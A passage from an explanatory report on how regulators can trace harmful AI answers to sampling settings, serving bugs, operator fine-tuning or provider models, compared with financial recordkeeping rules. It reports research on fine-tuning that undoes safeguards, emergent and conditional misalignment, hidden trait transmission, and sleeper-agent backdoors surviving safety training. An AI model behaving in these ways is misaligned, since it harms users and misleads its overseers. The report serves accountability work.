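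Tests on direct harmful requests mostly show smaller effects at ordinary temperatures. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that one small model gave unsafe answers 3.9% of the time at temperature 0, 3.4% at 1.0 and 8.3% at 1.3. The rate fell to 5.7% at 1.6, where the output was breaking down. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 didn't necessarily weaken safeguards.

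*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks generally succeeded more often as temperature, top-p and top-k rose. Temperature had the largest effect. On one set of attacks, the success rate climbed sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

Changing the seed can change a model's response even when the average risk barely changes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, using four temperatures and five seeds. For 18–28% of requests, depending on the model, the response changed between refusing, partly answering and fully answering. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the response in this way for 5.1% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 23.6% at 1.0. Yet the models fully answered harmful requests least often at 1.0, perhaps because some answers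 were incoherent.

General findings like these can't settle a particular case. The better test is to run the recorded prompt many times on the version that was in service, once with the recorded settings and once with the provider's defaults. If 30 of 1,000 answers gave a dangerous dose at the pharmacy's temperature of 1.3, and only 3 of 1,000 did at the default, the setting probably accounts for about nine in ten of the dangerous answers at 1.3. But with only three cases at the default, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from under one to about nine in 1,000, so the investigator would want more runs. If both settings gave about 30, the temperature probably wasn't the cause.

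### When the provider's software is the cause

The operator usually chooses the temperature and top-p, unless it accepts the provider's defaults or the model doesn't use the operator's values. An operator that runs the model itself also controls the sampling software. Otherwise the provider or hosting company controls it, and a fault in that software can change the answers even when the operator has chosen sensible settings.

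Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case of this in August and September 2025. Engineers had changed how Claude selected tokens on Google's TPU chips, which exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to give completely wrong results, and the shortcut could drop the most probable token.

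In the dosage example, losing "10" would raise the chance of "100" from 9% to 27% at a temperature of 1. An investigator who checked only the weights and the pharmacy's log of the settings it had requested would find nothing wrong, because the loss would affect neither.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and believed it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The bug didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, so two operators using the same model and settings could have had different risks of encountering it.

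Even Anthropic's engineers found the bug hard to trace. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy controls also limited the engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

A replay on correctly working software might have detected such a fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a related bug in which, for 1% of tokens, the software picked uniformly at random from the two or the 32 most likely options. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed the top-two version, but a score that counted only rare, large differences detected it with 10,000 tokens.

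The investigator would need answers recorded while the bug was active, because a replay of new answers would test the repaired software. The investigator could also ask the provider for a dated list of changes to its serving software and the chips and platforms each change affected. If the dangerous advice was generated between a faulty update and its reversal, the regulator has a reason to examine the provider's decisions before blaming the operator's settings.

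## Finding who changed the model by fine-tuning

If neither the settings nor the provider's software explains a harmful answer, someone may have changed the model itself by fine-tuning it. An operator who is allowed to fine-tune a model can change how it behaves, and so may be responsible for the result. If an overseer is allowed to fine-tune a copy, they can test whether a particular change caused the harm. In the dosage example, the healthcare app's operator fine-tuned its own version, so the investigator needs to know whether the dangerous advice comes from that training or from the provider's original model.

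### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

Researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, so that it complied with requests it used to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work from 2023 onwards in which even harmless data, as few as 100 examples, severely weakened a model's safeguards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews later studies that linked the damage to examples that resemble harmful ones and to statistical outliers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes training three newer models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Their harmfulness scores rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

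Those experiments concern people who ask for something harmful. The patient asked an ordinary question, so a later discovery called emergent misalignment is more relevant. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as violent or illegal advice, 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

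The researchers also trained one group of comparison models on secure code, and another on the same flawed code but with requests that explicitly asked for the flaws, for example for use in teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned. A third group, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with them but didn't give the same harmful answers to ordinary questions. An investigator should therefore test a model with both harmful requests and ordinary questions, because it can pass one test and fail the other.

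The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues report that other teams got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%.

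The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

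shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the control models barely changed. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to lost ability. Qwen may have shifted so little because the training method left part of most of its layers unchanged.

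The same data can transform one model and barely affect another, so an investigator has to test the model in dispute instead of relying on published averages. The test questions should also cover the disputed behavior, which in the dosage case means asking about doses. The models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, yet they had become noticeably more discriminatory.

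Some of the evidence is less stable than the headline rates suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Further training on good examples seemed to reverse the effect quickly, but most of the recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

Reading an operator's training data may not reveal why its model misbehaves. In an experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote number sequences. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. An operator that used one model to generate training data for another could therefore pass on a fault that neither the operator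 nor a regulator would see in the data.

### Comparing the model with and without the changes

The most direct way to separate the provider's contribution from the operator's is to undo the operator's changes and see whether the harm remains. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that keeping the base version of a model makes this possible. If the base model behaves acceptably under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the operator's changes.

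The investigator needs three sets of answers to the same user prompts, with the same decoding settings and filters:

1. from the base model, with the operator's instructions;
2. from the fine-tuned model, with the operator's instructions;
3. from the fine-tuned model, without those instructions.

The table shows what different results would suggest, using hypothetical rates of dangerous advice in 1,000 answers per set.

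| Base model with instructions | Fine-tuned model with instructions | Fine-tuned model without instructions | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 6% | Fine-tuning caused the harm |
| 6% | 6% | 0.2% | The instructions caused it |
| 0.2% | 6% | 0.2% | Fine-tuning and the instructions caused it together |
| 6% | 6% | 6% | The base model is probably at fault |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 6% | Fine-tuning created a fault that the instructions suppress; check whether they were missing that day |
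| 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Fine-tuning fixed a fault; check whether the app was still using the base model |
| 6% | 0.2% | 6% | The present combination is safe; check whether either part was different that day |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | The cause is elsewhere, or the answer was a rare accident |

If all three rates are 6%, the investigator should also run the base model without the instructions. A rate of 6% in that test would confirm that the fault was in the provider's model. A rate of 0.2% would mean that the fine-tuning and the instructions can each cause the harm on their own.

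As with temperature, the rates can be used to estimate how much of the harm fine-tuning explains. If the fine-tuned model gives dangerous answers 6% of the time and the original 0.2%, fine-tuning accounts for about 58 of every 60 dangerous answers from the fine-tuned model. But if the two models gave only six dangerous answers between them, a split of five to one or worse would happen by chance about one time in five even if the true rates were equal.

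Comparing a model's answers with and without instructions matters because a fine-tuned model can look safe until a particular prompt brings out the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. With no system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it only to write its answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt, so neither the fine-tuning nor the instruction alone produced the high rate.

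If one company fine-tuned the model and another wrote its instructions, a fault that appears only when the two are combined would implicate both companies. Each might have missed the fault when testing its own part. Records of the fine-tuning job can show who ordered it, and statistical tests of whether one model's weights derive from another's can help confirm that the investigator has the right base model.

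A harmless base model doesn't completely clear its provider either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that training on four unrelated subjects drew on the same pattern of internal activity, which was already in the model. Removing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The operator's data may therefore trigger a weakness the provider accidentally built in.

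Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds for commercial models, a provider that sells fine-tuning might be able to foresee some of these failures. A regulator could still fairly say that the operator's training caused the harm, but might also ask why the provider didn't warn its customers.

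### Retraining a copy on the operator's data

The comparison can show that fine-tuning caused the harm without showing what in the training was responsible. An overseer with fine-tuning rights can investigate this by repeating the training:

1. Obtain the base version, the operator's dataset and the training settings, such as the number of passes through the data.
2. Train several copies on that dataset, changing only the random seed.
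3. Train the same number of copies on the same questions with corrected answers of similar length.
4. Ask every copy the patient's question many times and compare the rates of dangerous advice.

If only the copies trained on the operator's answers give dangerous doses, something in those answers is the cause. If the copies trained on other answers do too, fine-tuning probably weakened the model regardless of what the answers contained. If neither group does, the operator may have handed over an incomplete dataset or the wrong settings, or the original run may have turned out unusually badly. The overseer can narrow the cause by removing one batch of suspect examples at a time.

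Training runs on the same data differ because the software usually shuffles the examples and may start any newly added weights at random values. The differences can be very large. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data, which included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life. They added an instruction during training to contain the effect of these answers, and later excluded one copy in which it failed. Given the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining nine never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

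One retraining run that doesn't produce the fault is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. If a dataset produces the fault in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that a single run won't show it, but only about a 3% chance that none of ten runs will. Repeated runs also strengthen evidence that a dataset causes the fault. Suppose the overseer trains five copies on the original answers and five on corrected ones, and all five in the first group give more dangerous advice than any in the second. If the answers made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252.

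These tests don't always require the weights. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and a regulator could do the same with any model whose provider offers this service. But the provider's filters might reject the operator's data, which may also contain patients' records that the regulator can't lawfully send to another company.

Charnock and colleagues discuss fine-tuning access for a different purpose: testing whether a model is dangerous before its release. They argue that queries alone can't cover the range of possible prompts and have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger. Fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data can bring out hidden harmful behaviour and give a better estimate of the most a model can do. They consider this access especially valuable when customers can also fine-tune the model.

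If an overseer trains a model to give dangerous doses and succeeds, the result shows that the model can learn to do so, which is probably true of most models, but not that the operator's training taught it to. Retraining on the operator's data is much better evidence because it tests the change that someone actually made.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator's datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help an attacker if leaked. They still think companies could offer evaluators unfiltered fine-tuning now, with suitable legal and technical protections, and note that OpenAI has previously let evaluators fine-tune on their own data.

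### Fingerprints planted before release

A provider can also make its model easier to recognise later by fine-tuning it before release to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, such as a string of unrelated words. If an operator claims to have built its own model, a regulator can send the prompt to the operator's service. The expected reply would be strong evidence that the operator's model descends from the provider's. Unlike tests that compare weights, this test needs only query access.

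A planted fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, so research on backdoors gives some idea of how well it might survive later training. Betley and colleagues cite 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. Dubiński and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Prompts resembling the code training data still produced misaligned answers, but only 0.41% of the time.

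Both experiments involved harmful behaviour, and a reply that the provider designed to last might survive better. A regulator can also still use a weakened fingerprint by repeating the prompt. If the model gives the reply 0.41% of the time, 1,000 attempts would have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once. If the reply is a long random string, an unrelated model would almost never produce it.

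Planting several fingerprints helps further. Suppose a provider plants ten, each with a 60% chance of surviving the operator's training and a 1-in-1,000 chance of matching an unrelated model. At least three would match in about 99% of tests on a descendant, and in about one in eight million tests on an unrelated model. This assumes that the fingerprints survive or disappear independently, which may be wrong if one round of training can erase them all. A provider should test this by fine-tuning its own copies on the kinds of data its customers use.

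The main weakness of these fingerprints is that they must stay secret. Anyone who learns the prompt and reply can train another model to imitate the fingerprint, or train it out of a copied model. Operators can also log the prompts a regulator sends them, so each prompt becomes less reliable after its first use. A provider could deposit hashes of its fingerprints with the regulator when it releases the model, to prove later that it hadn't invented them after a dispute began.

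The pharmacy and the symptom checker would still give the same secret reply, because they use the same weights. The provider could add a different fingerprint to each customer's fine-tuned version, which would let a regulator recognise the healthcare app's copy even if someone leaked it and ran it elsewhere.

### When a modifier becomes the provider in EU law

Showing that the healthcare app's training caused the harm doesn't make the app the model's provider under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original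 model.

A business may not know how much computing power the original took and may be unable to estimate it. It then uses one of two fixed thresholds, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

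Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. If the provider trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the healthcare app would need to train the whole model on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. A dataset of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each has 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that amount. Yet 6,000 examples were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a modification changed a model's behaviour.

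The European Commission calls the criterion indicative, so a smaller but riskier modification could still count as significant. Its *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original computing power, though it also calls for case-by-case assessment. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

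The Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 apply to providers of general-purpose models, so they would probably not cover the healthcare app. A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models.

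It can also be unclear who modified the model. An operator may upload its data to the provider's fine-tuning service, which changes the weights on the provider's computers, and the provider keeps the modified model. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of the two modified the model. For attribution, the investigator should also record who chose the data, since a provider could control the weights without having read any of the training examples.

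The business behind the healthcare app may still be the provider of an AI *system*, even if it is not the provider of the model. Hacker and Holweg explain that a business can become a system provider by building a general-purpose model into an application. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts another system for a high-risk purpose. The business behind the app could therefore have serious duties under the Act.

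### Who should be responsible for modifications

Hacker and Holweg propose adding a risk assessment to the compute threshold, so that a small modification could count as substantial if it created or increased a danger. For example, if an organisation fine-tuned a powerful model on hate speech and only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting model. They also want to use the same test to determine who counts as a manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, so that a business that substantially modifies a model could be liable for its defects.

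Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, are more cautious about regulating developers who modify existing models. These developers are numerous, range from individuals to large corporations, and often lack the access or information to find the risks they create. Rules for all of them could be hard to enforce and could discourage useful products. But the original developers can't predict every modification, and might respond to stricter duties by forbidding harmless ones.

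Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and downstream businesses, and requiring the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add targeted duties for downstream businesses only where those businesses can still make the risks unacceptable.

The experiments on emergent misalignment strengthen the case for placing some duties on operators that fine-tune models, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject it was trained on. They also show why a duty to avoid every such change would be unrealistic. A narrower duty to keep the dataset, training settings and before-and-after test results would cost much less. The provider would also need to keep the base version, since few operators have a copy. With the operator's records and the base version, a regulator could repeat the before-and-after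 comparison months later, even if the operator had since replaced its model.

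## Model risk rules and trading records in finance

Financial regulators have long had to find out why a computer program made a costly mistake, and they use two separate sets of records to do it. Under model risk rules, banks document the models they use, how they test them and who is responsible for them, which can help explain why a model tends to go wrong. Brokers and exchanges record individual orders under trading rules, so regulators can trace a particular order to the firm that sent it, and sometimes to the program.

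### What bank examiners could inspect from 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis and to banks' earlier reliance on models that badly underestimated their losses under stress.

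The guidance described what banks should document. Examiners have a general legal power to inspect a bank's affairs, so they could ask to see:

- **The inventory:** a list of models in use, under development or recently retired, with each model's purpose, inputs, last update and the people responsible for it.
- **Validation reports:** evidence that a model's design was sound, that the bank monitored it, and that its predictions matched what happened. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the guidance also covered checks of the computer code.
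- **Evidence of "effective challenge":** criticism of a model by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get it changed.
- **Supplier files:** the seller's evidence about how it designed and tested a model. If the seller kept its code secret, the bank had to rely more on testing the model from outside.

Examiners can sometimes go directly to the supplier. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were performing them itself. Whether the Act covers a language model's provider would depend on the service. If it does, a bank examiner could seek information from the provider directly, whereas the pharmacy's regulator in the dosage example may have to ask the EU's AI Office for information about the underlying model.

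SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but banks spent heavily on following it. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text accompanies the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026).

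| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development, as "common industry practice" |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | The quality of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Checks of computer code | Discussed | Not discussed |
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
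| Failure to follow it | Examiners often treated it as prescriptive, according to the industry | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change to the inventory could make attribution harder. A customer may complain about a decision months after the bank has replaced the model that made it, and a list of current models won't include the old one. Banks can still record retired models, but the guidance no longer specifically tells them to.

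The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance because they considered these models "novel and rapidly evolving". A machine-learning model that scores loan applications can still fall within the guidance, while a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans does not. Examiners can nevertheless ask about the chatbot. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for excluded systems and that supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

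The agencies also promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't appear to have published one by early December 2026, but supervisors have started examining the subject. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

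On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the others. It has sixteen components, including third-party risk, testing, and documentation and auditability.

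Some of the suggested records would help an investigator. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document who or what can call on a system, which data it can use and which actions it can take. A bank may also include prompts, outputs and logs in its data governance. These records are optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements, so an examiner could find excellent logs at one bank and none at another.

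### Why an inventory can't attribute a single decision

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant on 3 March, and the applicant believes a model made a mistake. The bank's model inventory shows that it had approved version 4 of its scoring model for such loans. A validation report shows that version 4 often underestimates the income of self-employed people. This makes a mistake more plausible, but an employee may have overruled the model, or the bank's software may still have been running version 3.

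Validation results can provide some statistical evidence of whether the model or an employee made a decision. If the model wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy self-employed applicants and employees wrongly refuse 1%, a wrongful refusal is four times as likely when the model decides (a likelihood ratio of 4). That is weak evidence about one applicant, because if employees decided four times as many of these applications as the model did, a wrongful refusal would be equally likely to have come from either.

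The loan file is more useful. US fair lending rules generally require lenders to keep for 25 months a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and their stated reasons for any refusal. The rules don't expressly require a model's version number, so an investigator may need to identify it by matching the decision date with the lender's software deployment records.

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes testing whether an organisation can reconstruct one real decision from checkable records within a short time. The organisation would have to show what the system received and produced, who reviewed the result, what changed afterwards and which version was in use. Regulators would probably learn more about a bank's readiness from such a drill than from its policies, especially if they chose the case without warning.

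### Tracing an order to a firm

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had to combine data from many markets and firms, and took nearly five months to publish their full findings.

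Within weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020. The database covers US shares and options. An investigator who starts with a suspicious trade can use these fields to trace it:

| Field | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| Exchange's order ID | Which order led to the trade |
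| Broker's ID | Which firm sent that order to the exchange |
| Routed order ID | Which record at the previous firm matches it, if the order passed through several |
| Timestamp | When each firm received, changed or passed on the order |
| Firm Designated ID | Which account the order belonged to at the broker where it began |
| CAT Customer ID | Which accounts at other brokers belong to the same customer |

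Suppose the exchange's record lists Broker B. The routed order ID links B's record to one at Broker A, where the order began, and A's record identifies the account. Each firm reports its own handling of the order, so a missing report can leave a visible gap. The routed order ID is much like the shared identifiers that Ojewale and colleagues recommend for AI supply chains.

Brokers must generally keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. When two brokers' timestamps are closer together than that, an investigator may need the order IDs to establish which event came first.

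The CAT's operating budget for 2025 was nearly $250 million, on top of what brokers spend on reporting. The system handles hundreds of billions of records a day. At 500 billion records a day and 250 trading days a year, that budget would come to about $2 per million records. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the cost.

Critics also objected to a central database that could link investors' identities to their trades. In 2020 the SEC allowed firms to stop reporting social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it also exempted them from reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. A regulator can still follow one customer across several brokers using the CAT Customer ID, but has to ask a broker for the person's name. AI companies could similarly use coded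 user IDs in their logs and store names separately.

### Tracing an order to a program

The CAT has no field that names the program behind an order, but EU records do. A 2014 directive on financial markets, known as MiFID II, requires trading venues to make their members identify the algorithms that generate orders. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580 sets out the fields that a venue must keep, including these:

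| Field | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| Member ID | Which firm submitted the order |
| Direct electronic access | Whether a client sent it using the member's connection |
| Client ID | Which client it was for |
| Investment decision within firm | Which person or algorithm decided to buy or sell |
| Execution within firm | Which person or algorithm decided how to carry out the order |

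Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A separate regulation on reporting trades requires a firm to give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

A regulator can start with an order, find the firm from the member ID, and ask that firm about "algorithm 17". The firm's change record might show that an engineer altered the algorithm two days earlier and that a manager approved the change. These records cover much of what someone investigating an AI model would want to know about who changed the model or its instructions.

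The two algorithm fields would also be useful in logs of AI agents' actions. One program may choose an action while another carries it out, and a log that records only one of them could lead an investigator to the wrong company.

However, the firm supplies the identifier, and the venue cannot independently check which program ran. The identifier is a claim by the firm, like a model name in an AI company's log. The rules also leave some room for judgement about when modified code becomes a new algorithm, so one identifier may cover several versions. An investigator should therefore compare it with the firm's software records.

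### Attribution in the Knight Capital case

The 2012 fault at Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed how much an investigation can depend on a firm's internal records. On 1 August, Knight's order router, SMARS, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions.

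The SEC traced the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. It didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
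4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

The SEC's findings answer questions much like those in an AI investigation:

| Question | Finding | Records that bear on it |
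|---|---|---|
| Which firm? | Knight | Orders and trades in the market |
| Which program? | Power Peg on the eighth server | The code installed on each server, and error e-mails |
| Which requests? | 212 customer orders | Orders entering the router |
| Whose decisions? | The technician missed a server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check | Deployment history and internal procedures |

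Regulators could answer the first question from market records, but they needed information from inside Knight to answer the second and fourth. Even staff who had that information struggled to use it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

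Knight's staff could also see a large position building up in one internal account, but that account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. An AI operator faces a similar problem when several applications share an API key.

The fault also shows the danger of testing only one copy of a system. At first, an investigator who picked a SMARS server at random would have had a seven in eight chance of choosing one that worked correctly. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from those seven servers, which caused more orders to activate the old Power Peg code on them. Tests of the same server before and after that change could have given different results.

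Knight's formal documentation was much less helpful. SEC rules required Knight to have a written description of its risk controls. Early drafts omitted important trading groups, and Knight was still adding missing systems in July 2012. Its reviewers had to correct the document before they could evaluate the controls. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it relied on a provider's standard documentation.

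Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to markets. One technician's mistake was the immediate cause, but the SEC held the firm responsible for its lack of controls. With AI, too, regulators may need to look beyond the person who made a faulty change to establish whose decisions allowed the harm.

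### The dispute over trading source code

Regulators have already fought with companies over access to software that the companies valued as much as AI providers value model weights. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required certain automated traders to keep their source code in a repository. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code as an ordinary business record, without a subpoena.

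Trading firms objected that their source code contained their strategies and that hackers might steal it from government computers. They also wanted to keep being able to challenge a demand before handing anything over. CFTC Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo supported these objections and argued that the proposal threatened the owners' constitutional rights.

In 2016 the CFTC revised its Regulation AT proposal so that its staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. Critics still objected, partly because a special call didn't give firms the same protections as a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and later adopted broad principles requiring exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading.

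The withdrawal left the CFTC's subpoena power intact, so the main dispute was over the conditions for access. Investigators can also learn about a program from the people who built it. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was convicted in 2015 of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that acted "like a decoy". The testimony was direct evidence of Coscia's purpose, which investigators could only have inferred from order records alone.

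The objections to Regulation AT apply at least as strongly to weights. A thief can run a stolen AI model straight away, whereas a stolen trading program may lose its value once competitors know the strategy. Weights are also harder to interpret than source code, because the rule that produced an answer isn't written in any single line. The European Commission can already request weights, but testing them on the provider's premises would avoid much of the dispute about custody. Regulators would probably find better evidence of intention in design documents and interviews with engineers.

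### What brokers should keep when they use AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, has been more specific than bank regulators about AI records. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it suggested that firms using generative AI store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also suggested that firms track the actions and decisions of AI agents.

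FINRA's suggestions aren't new legal requirements, but older rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. The SEC requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. This requirement would normally cover a chatbot's investment advice to a customer and the customer's question. It's less clear whether a broker must keep the system prompt or an unsent draft.

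FINRA acknowledged some of this uncertainty in April 2025, when it asked for comments on modernising its rules and raised AI-generated meeting summaries as a recordkeeping issue. Even so, the three-year rule gives investigators far more time than they would have with many AI providers, which keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Investigators examining a broker's chatbot should therefore usually ask the broker first.

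Bank supervisors are still working out what banks should obtain from suppliers. They have proposed new guidance on third-party risk and extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Why AI outputs are harder to trace than trades

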